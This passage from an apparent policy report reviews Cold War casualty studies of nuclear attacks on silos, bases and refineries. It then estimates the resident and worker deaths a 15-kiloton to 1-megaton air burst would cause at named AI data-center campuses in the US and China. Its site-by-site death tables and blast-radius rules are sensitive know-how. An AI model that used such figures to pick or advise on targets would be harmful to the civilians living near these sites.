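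The choice of targets affected civilian casualties because bomber and submarine bases were often near cities. Silos stood in open country, so the blast from an attack on them would do relatively little harm to civilians. OTA noted that an attack on Griffiss Air Force Base, near Utica and Rome in New York State, would endanger nearly 200,000 people from the immediate effects alone. More than 200,000 people were within reach of an attack on the submarine base near Charleston, South Carolina.

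Better shelter could reduce deaths by more than additional targets increased them. In the 1975 figures, an attack on silos, bomber bases and submarine bases killed 3.2 million people when the population had good shelter. An attack on the silos alone killed 5.6 million when the analysts cut the original protection factors by a quarter. The wider attack would not kill fewer people if shelter were the same, so comparing only the totals would give the wrong idea of which attack is deadlier.

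### OTA's counterforce case

The Senate committee wrote to OTA that the 1975 review had led to "substantially improved analyses", and asked for a broader study. OTA published that study in 1979, with a Soviet counterforce attack on the United States as one of its cases. OTA collected studies that government agencies had made between 1974 and 1978 and examined why their results differed so much, but did not run a new calculation. It did not assess how many weapons the attack would destroy, and it assumed that no further nuclear attacks would follow, though it called this assumption "questionable at best".

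The studies estimated that an attack on silos alone would kill 2 to 20 million Americans in the first 30 days, and that an attack on silos, bomber bases and submarine bases would kill 2 to 22 million. Attacking the bases as well would kill more people if everything else stayed the same, but the two ranges are similar because the other assumptions varied so much. About as many people would be injured as killed.

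OTA's appendix shows how much of the range in estimated deaths from the wider attack was due to shelter. The death figure in the second row is a rough calculation from OTA's percentage, and the other death figures are OTA's own.

| Assumed shelter | Share of Americans killed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a protection factor of at least 25 | Under 1% | About 2 million |
| 90% use shelters with factors of 10 to 1,000, and the rest have 3 or 6 | 3% | About 6 million |
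| People use the shelters that existed in the 1970s | 7% | 14 million |
| Everyone has a protection factor of 3 | 11% | 22 million |

OTA considered 14 million more reasonable than either end of the range. It thought any figure below 8 to 10 million required quite optimistic assumptions, and that the top of the range was plausible only if the attack came without a preceding crisis in which people could learn about fallout.

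Estimated Soviet deaths seem to have depended more on the design of the attack than on shelter. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that an American attack on Soviet silos would kill 3.7 to 13.5 million people, depending on the attack, if 90 percent of city dwellers had shelter, and 6 to 27.7 million if only 10 percent did. Reducing shelter roughly doubled the estimated deaths, while changing the attack multiplied them by about four. OTA noted that an attack using small air bursts against all Soviet nuclear bases could kill far fewer people than an attack on the silos alone using one large ground burst each.

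OTA concluded that "no government could predict with any confidence" what a limited attack would do, even if the war did not escalate. It suggested that this uncertainty might matter more than the fact that the attack was limited. A leader who ordered one could not know whether it would kill 2 million people or 20 million, and the other side's leader would have to decide how to respond before the death toll was known.

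### The Princeton estimate

Until the mid-1980s, nearly everyone who could calculate the casualties from a nuclear attack worked for the government, mostly in secret. Daugherty and colleagues built their own model at Princeton from the 1980 census and Defense Department wind data. The counterforce attack they modeled used almost 3,000 warheads, totaling about 1,340 megatons, against 1,215 targets. The targets were 1,116 silos and launch-control centers, 34 bomber and tanker bases, 16 naval bases, 9 weapon depots, and 40 command, communication and warning sites. Each silo and control center was hit with one low airburst and one ground burst, each of half a megaton.

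The estimates ranged from 13 to 34 million deaths and from 25 to 64 million total casualties, including deaths. These ranges cover typical winds for four different months, both models of blast and fire, three values of the LD50 and a range of cancer risks. No month's winds led to the fewest deaths for every target. The winds that caused the most fallout deaths from the attack on the silos tended to cause the fewest from the rest of the attack.

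The lowest Princeton figure, 13 million, is close to the Pentagon's highest, 16.3 million. The Pentagon's high case assumed about the same shelter as the Princeton estimate, but its analysts made other choices that lowered the death toll. They used the overpressure model, set the LD50 at 450 rads and left out cancer deaths. They assumed March winds, which raised the number of deaths from the silo attack, but omitted most of the command sites, weapon depots and naval ports, which accounted for a large share of the deaths in the Princeton estimate.

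The two groups' estimates for an attack on the silos alone were close when they used similar assumptions. Daugherty and colleagues calculated 4.9 million deaths with February winds when they adopted the Pentagon's LD50 and left out cancer. The Pentagon calculated 5.6 million with March winds, similar assumptions about shelter and slightly larger weapons. Their disagreement therefore probably came mainly from their assumptions rather than their methods. Both groups could still have made the same mistake, so the agreement does not prove either figure right.

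Even 34 million is probably not an upper limit. The Princeton target list left out the airfields bombers would move to in a crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States sent bombers to 40 civilian airports, many of them near major cities. The estimate also left out later deaths from hunger, disease and exposure, which the authors thought could equal or exceed the direct deaths.

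Daugherty and colleagues also calculated the deaths from a smaller attack, which shows how much the silos' remoteness reduced casualties. This attack left out the silos and put a single 1-megaton air burst over each of the other 99 nuclear sites. Those sites included bases outside Chicago, Milwaukee and Phoenix, and the Pentagon and White House in Washington. The attack could kill more than 10 million people, or about 100,000 per warhead. The silo attack killed 4.9 million with more than 2,200 warheads, or about 2,200 people per warhead. The choice between the overpressure and mass-fire models could account for up to a factor of four in this difference. Even after dividing by four, a warhead aimed at one of the 99 sites would kill, on average, more than ten times as many people as one aimed at a silo.

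Putting missile silos in remote areas reduced the number of civilians each warhead would kill. An attack on the silos would still kill millions because it would require so many warheads, about half of which would explode on the ground.

### From silos to data centers

An AI campus may be as remote as a missile silo, but it is much weaker. Silos can survive enormous pressure, so every study assumed explosions at or near the ground. A data center is an ordinary building that an attacker could wreck without a ground burst. There would then be little local fallout, which was the main cause of death in the silo studies. There are also far fewer large AI campuses than the thousand or so silos, so the totals of 5 or 20 million deaths don't apply to them.

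It would also be wrong to multiply the average of 2,200 deaths per warhead by the number of campuses, because doses from neighboring explosions add up. Suppose one ground burst would give a distant town an outdoor dose of 5 rads, which would make nobody ill. Three hundred such bursts on a missile field upwind would give the same town 1,500 rads, enough to kill many people indoors. The average therefore overstates the deaths one explosion would cause far downwind, but it could badly understate the deaths from an explosion close to a town.

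One attack in the 1975 figures is a better match for strikes on data centers because its targets, five large military airfields, are also not hardened. The Pentagon estimated that one 200-kiloton warhead on each airfield would kill 70,000 people, or 14,000 per base. With 1.2-megaton warheads, the estimate rose to 210,000, or 42,000 per base. Aiming the larger warheads to one side of the bases reduced the total to 135,000, or 27,000 per base.

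These numbers fit the simple blast model well. Six times the yield should cover about 3.3 times the area, and the deaths tripled. If the explosions were air bursts, a rough calculation with the overpressure model implies about 300 people per square km around the bases, far more than in open country but fewer than in a typical suburb. The numbers also make Schlesinger's first estimate of 15,000 to 25,000 deaths believable for one or two warheads on bases like these, though not for an attack on the whole missile force.

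Officials could easily repeat the mistakes of 1974. Schlesinger was arguing for limited nuclear options when he gave his low numbers, and an official who favored a strike on AI campuses would have the same reason to accept a low estimate without checking its assumptions. The estimate might depend on the fireball staying off the ground, people near the campus going indoors and staying there, or the wind blowing away from the nearest city.

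The target list is the part of an estimate most worth checking, because one site near a city can add more deaths than all the remote sites combined. Suppose an attacker detonated a 1-megaton weapon in the air over each of ten campuses in countryside with 10 people per square km. Under the overpressure model, about 13,000 people would die, not counting the campuses' own workers. Adding one campus in a suburb with 1,000 people per square km would raise the total to about 141,000.

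## What did studies of attacks on factories and refineries find?

Like AI campuses and unlike missile silos, refineries and factories are not hardened, and companies choose their locations for commercial reasons. Two American studies each estimated that nuclear attacks on such plants would kill millions of people, mainly because so many of the plants were in or beside cities.

### The refinery case

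Besides attacks on missile bases, OTA considered a small nuclear attack on a country's economy, which it believed no one else had examined in recent years. A contractor designed two such attacks, one by each superpower on the other, each using ten missiles. The attacks had to cause economic damage that would take a very long time to repair, "without any effort either to maximize or to minimize human casualties". Oil refineries were suitable targets because they were vital, few in number and slow to rebuild. Defense Department agencies then calculated the deaths with the methods they used in their own studies.

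Each missile carried several warheads, so ten missiles produced more than 70 explosions. The Soviet attack hit the 77 largest American refineries. The American attack hit 24 Soviet refineries and used the leftover warheads on 34 petroleum storage sites.

| | Soviet attack on the United States | American attack on the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 80 of 1 megaton | 64 of 40 kilotons and 9 of 170 kilotons |
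| Refining capacity destroyed | 64% | 73% |
| Deaths with air bursts | 5.0 million | 0.8 to 1.5 million |
| Deaths with ground bursts | 3.2 million | 1.0 million |
| Injuries | 3.9 to 4.9 million | 2.5 to 3.8 million |

The estimate of Soviet deaths is a range because nobody had data on the housing near Soviet refineries. Air bursts would kill 1,458,000 people if everyone lived in single-story buildings and 836,000 if everyone lived in multistory buildings, which OTA thought was closer to the truth. The ground-burst figure assumes single-story housing.

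Ground bursts killed fewer people than air bursts in both countries, the reverse of what the silo studies found. People lived close to the refineries, so the wider blast of an air burst killed more of them than fallout would have. In the American ground-burst calculation, fallout caused only 312,000 of the 3.2 million deaths. The fallout figure depends on the wind and on the assumption that people used basements and public shelters. OTA asked whether fallout from the Gulf Coast would blow toward Atlanta, Miami, Cuba or Venezuela. By the same reasoning, an air burst would probably kill more civilians than a ground burst at an AI campus beside a town, and fewer at an isolated one.

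The American estimate is probably low because it left out deaths from fire and assumed that a tenth of the people in large cities had already left because of rising tension. It also assumed that every warhead hit its target. Misses might have spared some refineries, but OTA thought they could well have increased the number of deaths.

### A few places account for many of the deaths

Each missile's warheads had to land in the same region, so OTA's tables divide each attack into ten regional groups. The table below shows some of the highest and lowest figures. The last column is a rough calculation, and the Soviet figures assume single-story housing.

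| Group | Share of national capacity destroyed | Deaths | Deaths per 1% of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (larger group) | 7.8% | 1,252,000 | 161,000 |
| New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware | 7.9% | 845,000 | 107,000 |
| Texas (largest group) | 14.9% | 472,000 | 32,000 |
| Louisiana | 3.6% | 278,000 | 77,000 |
| Around Kirishi, USSR | 6.2% | 493,000 | 80,000 |
| Around Ishimbai, USSR | 8.7% | 25,000 | 3,000 |

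Every American group received eight 1-megaton warheads, so the differences between them come almost entirely from where people lived. The larger California group had four and a half times as many deaths as the Louisiana group. It accounted for about a quarter of all American deaths and an eighth of the refining capacity destroyed. (OTA's regional figures add up to about 3 percent more than its national total, so one of them may be slightly off.)

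The Soviet groups varied even more. The group around Kirishi had about 20 times as many deaths as the one around Ishimbai and accounted for a third of the national total. OTA labels each group only by its approximate center, and the town of Kirishi was much too small to have that many victims, so most of them presumably lived elsewhere in the region, perhaps near a refinery or storage site on the edge of a larger city.

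In Philadelphia, which had two of the targeted refineries, about 155,000 people lived within 2 miles (3 km) of the two explosions, and 135,000 of them died. Another 630,000 lived between 2 and 5 miles away, and 275,000 of them died. If there had been no houses within 2 miles of either refinery, about a third of these deaths would not have occurred. The other two-thirds were among people who lived farther out, and a company would be unlikely to buy a buffer wide enough to include their homes.

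### Distance or smaller warheads?

Roughly five times as many Americans as Soviet citizens died in these calculations, although the American attack destroyed a larger share of its target industry. The ratio is 3.5 if Soviet housing was single-story and 6 if it was multistory. The lower ratio is the fairer comparison, because the calculation of American deaths assumed that most people had no more protection from blast than a single-story house provides.

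According to OTA, the gap arose because Soviet refineries were farther from cities and American warheads were smaller, so fewer people were within their lethal range. Supporters of remote siting cannot conclude from the numbers that distance accounted for most of the gap.

OTA's tables list the "equivalent megatons" used in each attack, which measure how much ground the warheads can cover with a given blast pressure. By the cube-root rule for blast, the area grows as the yield to the power of two-thirds, so:

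equivalent megatons = number of warheads × (yield in megatons)^(2/3)

A 40-kiloton warhead counts as about 0.12 equivalent megatons. The whole American attack comes to 10.4 equivalent megatons and the Soviet attack to 80, so the American warheads covered about an eighth of the area. If people had lived equally densely around the targets in both countries, the American attack would have killed about 650,000 people. The estimated toll was higher, at 836,000 to 1,458,000. By this rough calculation, the smaller warheads explain the whole gap between the two countries' death tolls.

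OTA could still have been right about where Soviet refineries were. More than half of the targets in the American attack were storage sites, and some of those may have been in towns. In the United States, many refineries were close together, with three in one Texas town, so some people were within range of more than one explosion. Both would hide the benefit of distance in the national totals. The study does not include a calculation with 1-megaton warheads on the Soviet targets, which would have helped to separate the two causes.

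A company can build a site far from houses, but how much that protects people also depends on the weapon the attacker chooses. By OTA's figures, a 40-kiloton air burst would cause third-degree burns to everyone exposed to the flash within 2.8 km. That range grows to 4.8 km for a 170-kiloton burst and 9.6 km for a 1-megaton one. Someone outdoors 5 km from a targeted refinery would be just outside the burn range of the 170-kiloton burst but well inside that of the 1-megaton one.

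### After the refinery attack

Most of the deaths would occur within 30 days, but OTA expected hardship to last for years. Fires at refineries and storage tanks would burn for hours or days, and damaged chemical plants would leak poisons. In Philadelphia, eight major hospitals were close enough to be destroyed or severely damaged. Nine more were in the area where most of the injured would be, but rubble and fire would make them hard to reach. Electricity might be less of a problem, since one of the city's four main power plants would probably be undamaged and another could recover early. OTA also noted that much of the demand would disappear along with the factories and offices.

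The United States would have about a third of its refining capacity left. Other industries can raise output substantially in an emergency, but a typical refinery can raise it by only 4 percent. The government would have to ration fuel, giving priority to the armed forces, farms, railroads and emergency services. Millions of jobs depended on cars and cheap fuel, and OTA thought unusable factories and unemployed workers could together produce something like the Great Depression. Food would be less of a concern, because American farms used only 4 or 5 percent of the country's petroleum.

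Soviet farms used a third of the country's gasoline and diesel fuel. With less fuel, the government would probably send students, soldiers and factory workers into the fields and slaughter much of the livestock to save grain. OTA thought that the Soviet system was better at moving people and supplies in an emergency, and that daily life would be less disrupted than in the United States. But it also thought the loss of fuel might well cause more misery in the Soviet Union, even though far fewer people there would die immediately. OTA did not estimate how many people would die from these shortages.

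Destroying an AI campus would not cut off fuel for tractors or heating oil for homes, but damage to its power supply could have wider effects even if the campus was remote.

### Cities, factories and bases

Seven years later, Daugherty and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by using the same weapon on every target. They calculated the deaths from a single 1-megaton air burst over each target on three lists. The first list had the centers of the 100 largest American urban areas. The second had 101 final-assembly factories that a Defense Department contractor had ranked as the most important targets in American military industry. The third had the 99 nuclear bases and command sites from their study of attacks on American nuclear forces.

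The table gives the deaths in millions, first under the overpressure model and then under the mass-fire model with three sizes of fire.

| Targets | Overpressure | Fire radius 8 km | Fire radius 12 km | Fire radius 15 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 city centers | 14 | 23 | 42 | 56 |
| 101 factories | 11 | 17 | 29 | 38 |
| 99 nuclear bases and command sites | 3 | 6 | 11 | 19 |

Aiming at factories instead of city centers reduced deaths by only a fifth to a third. Most of the factories were in major urban areas, including Boston, Detroit, Los Angeles and Seattle, and nearly as many people lived around them as around the city centers. An attacker could kill 11 million people this way and still truthfully say that people were not the target. Daugherty and colleagues note that American officials had said they did not target population as such, and conclude that a similar statement from Soviet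 planners "should not give us a great deal of comfort".

Under the overpressure model, attacks on the bases killed about a fifth as many people as attacks on the city centers. That share rose with the size of the assumed fire, reaching a third at a radius of 15 km. Many of the bases were just outside cities, so a larger fire reached suburbs that a smaller one did not. Estimates for such places are therefore less certain than those for city centers. Between the lowest and highest figures in the table, deaths rise fourfold for the city centers and more than sixfold for the bases.

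### How far the comparison holds for AI campuses

The attack on American refineries that OTA studied also used 1-megaton air bursts, so the table below includes it alongside the Princeton targets. The figures are rough calculations. The last column uses the earlier rule that, under the overpressure model, such an explosion kills as many people as live on about 128 square km.

| Targets | Deaths per explosion | Implied people per square km |
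|---|---|---|
| City centers | 140,000 | 1,100 |
| Factories | 109,000 | 850 |
| Refineries | 63,000 | 490 |
| Nuclear bases and command sites | 30,000 | 240 |
| Open country, for comparison | 1,300 | 10 |

The two studies used different censuses and made different assumptions about shelter, so small differences in the table mean little. The large differences support the view that a campus really in open country would put far fewer people at risk than any of these industrial or military sites. But none of the groups of real targets had a death toll close to the one in the bottom row. Even the Louisiana refineries, the least deadly American group, averaged about 35,000 deaths per explosion.

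An attacker who picked only the more isolated sites would cause fewer casualties, but perhaps still a great many. Kristensen, Norris and Oelrich (2009), in *From Counterforce to Minimal Deterrence*, proposed that the United States keep nuclear weapons only to retaliate against a nuclear attack, and that it aim them at targets such as power plants and oil and metal refineries. Although they chose their examples to avoid cities, they found that a dozen typical warheads could kill or injure more than a million people, or over 80,000 per warhead. Much less powerful weapons reduced the number substantially. Kristensen and colleagues were arguing for this kind of targeting, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the casualties.

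Industrial sites tend to be near people for economic reasons. A factory needs workers who live within commuting distance. A refinery needs a port or pipeline to bring in crude oil, and benefits from having customers nearby. Over time, a large plant also attracts housing, suppliers and other plants.

AI campuses have more freedom in where they are built. Their product travels over cables, so customers can be thousands of miles away. A finished campus also needs few permanent staff for its size, so a town is less likely to grow around it, although construction may bring in a large temporary workforce. However, the need for a strong grid connection limits the choice of sites.

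A campus also tends to occupy a larger plot than an assembly plant, which keeps the nearest neighbors farther from the buildings. That distance could save many lives if the weapon were small, but it would do little against a 1-megaton air burst, because the 5-psi circle extends about 7 km from the explosion.

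## How many people would blast and fire kill at the largest AI campuses?

By rough calculation, a 1-megaton air burst would kill about 1,800 residents around Meta's Hyperion campus in rural Louisiana. In Northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, it would kill 83,000 to 150,000. The death toll would be between these figures at several campuses that look remote on a national map but are on the edge of a city.

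### The largest American campuses

The best public list comes from Epoch AI, a research group that finds AI data centers with satellite images, building permits and company statements. It covers 99 sites and ranks them by IT power, the electrical capacity of the computing hardware alone. Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 percent. These are the five largest:

| Campus | IT power (megawatts) | Surroundings |
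|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | Southern edge of Memphis |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | Farmland west of South Bend |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | Edge of Abilene |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | Suburb of Columbus |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | Outer suburb of Atlanta |

Three of the five are in metropolitan areas of more than a million people. The other two are near cities of 100,000 to 125,000.

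The ranking of the largest campuses changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first on November 6, 2026, and Colossus 2 second with 946 megawatts. Epoch expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so either campus could be larger. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

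Ranked by planned size instead, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin comes first, at 2,263 megawatts. New Carlisle follows at 1,925, then a Stargate campus in New Mexico at 1,750, Hyperion at 1,632 and Colossus 2 at 1,531. Epoch expects Colossus 2 to reach that size in 2027 and the others in 2028.

Epoch's definition of a data center makes it harder to count the people living nearby. Epoch treats buildings as one site if they have the same owner or operator and are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart). A campus can therefore have a town beside one end and fields around the other.

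### How close are data centers to people?

Pew Research Center (2026) found that 42 percent of Americans live within 5 miles (8 km) of an operating or planned data center of any kind, and 38 percent live that close to one already operating. A working paper described by Rogelberg (2026), in *Data centers are so hot their 'heat island' effect is raising temperatures*, estimated that 343 million people worldwide live within the roughly 6 miles (10 km) over which data centers warm their surroundings. A 1-megaton air burst would flatten houses within a similar distance, about 7 km.

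But most of these buildings are ordinary data centers, many of them small, and nobody trying to stop an AI project would have a reason to attack them.

The same caution applies to the research in NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine*. The researchers located 4,283 American data centers and found 97.5 percent of them inside metropolitan or micropolitan areas. The rest were on average 8.5 miles (14 km) from the nearest urban edge. The lead researcher, Maurizio Porfiri, said the result "dramatically challenged" the idea that data centers are in the middle of nowhere.

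The 97.5 percent figure shows that a city is usually somewhere in the area, but not that people live right next to the data centers. The US government defines metropolitan areas by whole counties, including farmland, and a micropolitan area's central town may have only 10,000 people. New Carlisle is surrounded by cornfields but counts as metropolitan because it is in the same county as South Bend.

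In the NYU study, the best predictor of where data centers go was how much electricity local generators could produce. Developers also like closed coal plants near cities, because the power lines are still there. Skilled workers and fast internet connections are further reasons to build near cities. A company that wanted to build far from people would have to give up some of these advantages or pay to recreate them.

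### Northern Virginia

The densest cluster is in Loudoun County, about 30 miles (50 km) from Washington. *Data Center Boom* (Murph, 2026) counts about 250 data centers there and describes a house in Sterling 200 yards from one. The center of the cluster, in nearby Ashburn, is known as Data Center Alley.

Data centers clustered in Loudoun County partly by historical accident. Ashburn had the internet's first interconnection point, where separate networks joined, according to the Central Pines Regional Council, a North Carolina planning body that has studied the county. County zoning then allowed data centers in the east, where most new housing was also going up. *POWERLESS* (2026), a University of California, Los Angeles, case study of the county, traces much of the clustering to rules from the early 2000s that classed data centers as office parks, which let companies build them without special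 permission.

There seems to be no public figure for how much of this is frontier AI, meaning the training and running of the most advanced models. *POWERLESS* sorts the county's data centers into those of the big cloud companies (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), those that rent space to many tenants, and the rest. The cloud companies seldom disclose how much power a building uses, and AI work is hard to identify from outside.

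Only 7 of the 99 sites on Epoch's list are in Virginia, compared with 15 in Texas. Epoch concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will use at least about 100 megawatts when finished, so it leaves out most of Loudoun's older and smaller buildings. Those buildings may run AI models for customers, but they mainly do general cloud computing, such as storing files and running websites and business software.

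An attacker who wanted to stop frontier AI might have little interest in most of Northern Virginia. But an attacker that regarded any large group of data centers as part of a rival's AI capacity would put the region near the top of its target list, and would kill far more people.

### China's western hubs

China has a national policy of moving computing away from its crowded east coast. The government launched the plan, called "East Data, West Computing", in full in 2022. It has eight regional hubs containing ten clusters of data centers, and several of the hubs are in western and northern provinces with cheap land and electricity. The policy resembles remote siting, though its aims are mainly economic.

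One of the clusters is Horinger, a rural county in Inner Mongolia administered by Hohhot, the regional capital. The data centers are south of the city. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the IT power of Huawei's campus there at 170 megawatts, which should rise to 351 in early 2028. One report suggests that the campus could eventually have 50 buildings, though Huawei has not confirmed this. In early November Epoch estimated that the campus had 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The share is between 5 and 6 percent with Epoch's newer figure for Colossus 2.

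Gui'an is a development zone between the cities of Guiyang and Anshun in the southwestern province of Guizhou. Huawei and Tencent have large data centers there, and much of the work is cloud storage. Guizhou is poor and mountainous, but Guiyang had about 6 million people in the 2020 census.

A more isolated example is Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans a site there of roughly one gigawatt that could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. TechNode (2026) reports that the company intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips and use them to run models, with no current plans to train models on them. Both accounts rely on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan. The location is also imprecise, because Ulanqab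 is an administrative city that covers about 54,500 square km, nearly the size of Croatia, and most of that is grassland and farms.

There is much less public information on China than on the United States. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the group's list covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a range from 30 to 79 percent, and most of the listed sites are American. American builders have to file public permits, while in many other countries Epoch must rely more on satellite images and news reports. China may well have large campuses that do not appear on any public list, and they could be more isolated than these three or less so.

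### How many people live nearby?

The population counts in the table below are rough calculations. They come from 2020 census totals for towns, counties and Chinese municipalities, with the people spread evenly over the land. The ideal source would be a gridded population dataset, such as WorldPop or the European Commission's GHS-POP, which estimates how many people live in each small square of the world, but there seems to be no published set of such counts for AI campuses.

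Where possible, each row uses two population densities, one from a sparsely populated area around the campus and one from a denser area nearby. The true density is probably between them.

| Place | Areas used (people per square km) | Within 5 km | Within 10 km | Within 20 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | Loudoun and Fairfax counties (670); Fairfax alone (1,140) | 53,000–90,000 | 210,000–360,000 | 840,000–1.4 million |
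| Colossus 2 | Shelby and DeSoto counties (350); city of Memphis (820) | 27,000–64,000 | 110,000–260,000 | 440,000–1 million |
| Gui'an | Anshun (270); Guiyang (750) | 21,000–59,000 | 85,000–240,000 | 340,000–940,000 |
| Abilene | Taylor and Jones counties (34); city of Abilene (450) | 3,000–35,000 | 11,000–125,000 | About 125,000 |
| Horinger | Horinger County (about 50); all of Hohhot (200) | 4,000–16,000 | 16,000–63,000 | 63,000–250,000 |
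| New Carlisle | LaPorte County (40) and St. Joseph County (115), both without their main cities | 3,000–9,000 | 13,000–36,000 | 50,000–145,000 |
| Ulanqab | All of Ulanqab (31) | 2,400 | 10,000 | 39,000 |
| Hyperion | Richland Parish (14) | 1,100 | 4,400 | 18,000 |

Applying Abilene's average density to the whole area within 10 km of the campus would give more people than the city has, so the table uses the city's total of about 125,000. The 20 km column shows the same total because nearly all of the city's residents live within that distance.

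A local study suggests that the figures in the first two rows are about right. Cork and Dominici (2026), in *Air Quality, Health, and Economic Impacts of the Vantage Data Center Facility*, modeled pollution from one data center's power plant in Sterling and found that 54,700 people live in the census tracts where fine-particle pollution would rise most. Those tracts follow the drift of the pollution rather than forming a circle, but their population is close to the low estimate for 5 km.

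Colossus 2 is at the Memphis city limits, between the suburbs of Whitehaven and Southaven, in a metropolitan area of 1.4 million people. Fairly new housing lines both sides of the road to it, according to GreenMoney's *Musk mugs Memphis again with xAI Colossus 2 data center*. The Mississippi Free Press interviewed a woman whose bedroom is a few hundred yards from the campus. The gas-fired plant that supplies the campus is across the state line in Mississippi. At least 10 schools, three daycares and 27 churches are within two miles of that plant, according to a local coalition cited by Scientific American.

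The estimates in the last two rows are the least certain because they use one average population density for a large area. Ulanqab's population is concentrated in Jining, an urban district with several hundred thousand residents. The table's figures are far too low if DeepSeek's site is beside Jining, and too high if it is on the grassland.

### Deaths from one explosion

The calculation assumes one air burst over the campus and uses the overpressure model, with death rates of 100, 50 and 5 percent in the three rings. The three yields are illustrative. Fifteen kilotons was the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, 100 kilotons is typical of many modern warheads, and 1 megaton allows comparison with the Cold War studies.

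The cube-root rule gives the radii for the smaller weapons:

| Yield | 10 psi | 5 psi | 2 psi | Area whose whole population would equal the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 kilotons | 1.2 km | 1.7 km | 3.0 km | 8 square km |
| 100 kilotons | 2.2 km | 3.2 km | 5.6 km | 28 square km |
| 1 megaton | 4.8 km | 7.0 km | 12 km | 128 square km |

The rule holds up well over a much larger range of yields. A table in *Cheap Method for Shielding a City from Rocket and Nuclear Warhead Impacts* (2008) lists the 5-psi distance as 0.6 km for 1 kiloton and 17 km for 20 megatons. Multiplying 0.6 km by the cube root of 20,000, the ratio of the two yields, gives 16 km.

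Nobody lives on the campus itself. Stargate Abilene occupies about 1,000 acres, or 4 square km, according to gentic.news' *Stargate Abilene*, so the low estimates subtract 4 square km from the areas above. The high estimates subtract nothing. This subtraction halves the estimated deaths from a 15-kiloton weapon but barely changes them for a 1-megaton weapon.

New Carlisle can serve as the worked example. With a 1-megaton air burst and the lower density of 40 people per square km:

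- The inner circle covers 72 square km and contains about 2,900 people, all of whom die.
- The ring from 4.8 to 7 km covers 82 square km and contains about 3,300 people, of whom about 1,600 die.
- The ring from 7 to 12 km covers 298 square km and contains about 12,000 people, of whom about 600 die.

That makes 5,100 deaths, or about 5,000 after subtracting the campus land. With 115 people per square km and no subtraction, the rings contribute 8,300, 4,700 and 1,700 deaths, for a total of about 15,000. The estimates for the 100-kiloton weapon range from about 1,000 deaths (24 × 40) to about 3,200 (28 × 115). For 15 kilotons, they range from 160 (4 × 40) to about 900 (8 × 115).

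The low end is probably more accurate for New Carlisle, because the town had only about 1,900 residents in 2020 and much of the higher density comes from suburbs on the far side of South Bend.

The same steps produce the other rows. These are rough calculations of immediate deaths among residents, without campus workers and without fallout.

| Place | 15 kilotons | 100 kilotons | 1 megaton |
|---|---|---|---|
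| Northern Virginia | 2,700–9,100 | 16,000–32,000 | 83,000–150,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,400–6,600 | 8,400–23,000 | 43,000–100,000 |
| Gui'an | 1,100–6,000 | 6,500–21,000 | 33,000–96,000 |
| Abilene | 140–3,600 | 800–13,000 | 4,200–58,000 |
| Horinger | 200–1,600 | 1,200–5,600 | 6,200–26,000 |
| New Carlisle | 160–900 | 1,000–3,200 | 5,000–15,000 |
| Ulanqab | About 200 | About 800 | About 4,000 |
| Hyperion | About 100 | About 350 | About 1,800 |

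The last two rows give single figures because they are based on only one density, not because they are more certain than the ranges above them.

The death toll in Northern Virginia would be similar to that at the American arms factories among the Cold War targets, while the tolls at Colossus 2 and Gui'an would be closer to those at the refineries. New Carlisle and Horinger would have fewer deaths than the nuclear bases and command sites, and only Ulanqab and Hyperion would come close to the figure for open country.

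Abilene has the widest range because the campus has ranchland on one side and a city on the other, so the toll depends on how many of the city's neighborhoods are inside the 7-km circle. A small weapon might reach hardly any of them, but a large one would kill many thousands of people, and quite possibly tens of thousands.

### If a mass fire formed

The estimates in the table include fire deaths only in the proportions seen at Hiroshima. If a 1-megaton weapon started a mass fire with a radius of 8 to 12 km, the estimates would rise to 100,000–440,000 deaths in Northern Virginia, 54,000–310,000 around Colossus 2 and 41,000–290,000 at Gui'an.

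These are upper estimates. At about 11 tonnes of fuel per resident, even Fairfax County would have only about 12.5 kg per square meter, a third of what some analysts thought a firestorm needs. The calculation leaves out trees, though, which would add fuel in Northern Virginia and the Memphis suburbs. The areas around New Carlisle and Hyperion probably have too little fuel for a mass fire.

The choice of model matters less for the smaller weapons. At 15 kilotons, the two models give almost the same number of deaths because the death rates in both come from a bomb of that size. At 100 kilotons, a mass fire would increase deaths by about half.

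### The people on the site

Fortune (2024) reported that an average data center often has fewer than 100 jobs, and that Google's two data centers in Loudoun County had created a total of only about 150. If all 250 of the county's data centers also averaged 75 workers, they would employ almost 19,000 people, spread across many sites and several shifts.

Construction crews can be much larger than the permanent staff. Gentic.news puts the peak workforce at Abilene at more than 6,400. The site compiles its reports from other sources, so this figure is somewhat less reliable, but it is about the expected size. When Louisiana announced Hyperion in 2024, state officials expected 5,000 construction workers at the peak and at least 500 permanent jobs.

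Any of the three yields would kill nearly everyone on a campus. With 5,000 construction workers at Hyperion, a 1-megaton weapon would kill almost three times as many workers as residents. With a 15-kiloton weapon, workers would make up about 98 percent of the dead.

Construction crews also stay for years, because companies build these campuses in stages. Workers began clearing land at New Carlisle in February 2024, and Epoch AI expects the last group of buildings to open in March 2028 (*Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*). For most of those four years, the campus runs AI models while crews are still building it. A rival worried about a fast-growing AI project would probably be most worried during this period.

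Construction workers are civilians, and so are the technicians who replace them. A government that saw an attack coming could evacuate either group, and a few thousand people with cars could leave a site quickly, but an attacker who wanted surprise would give no warning.

### How much does remoteness help?

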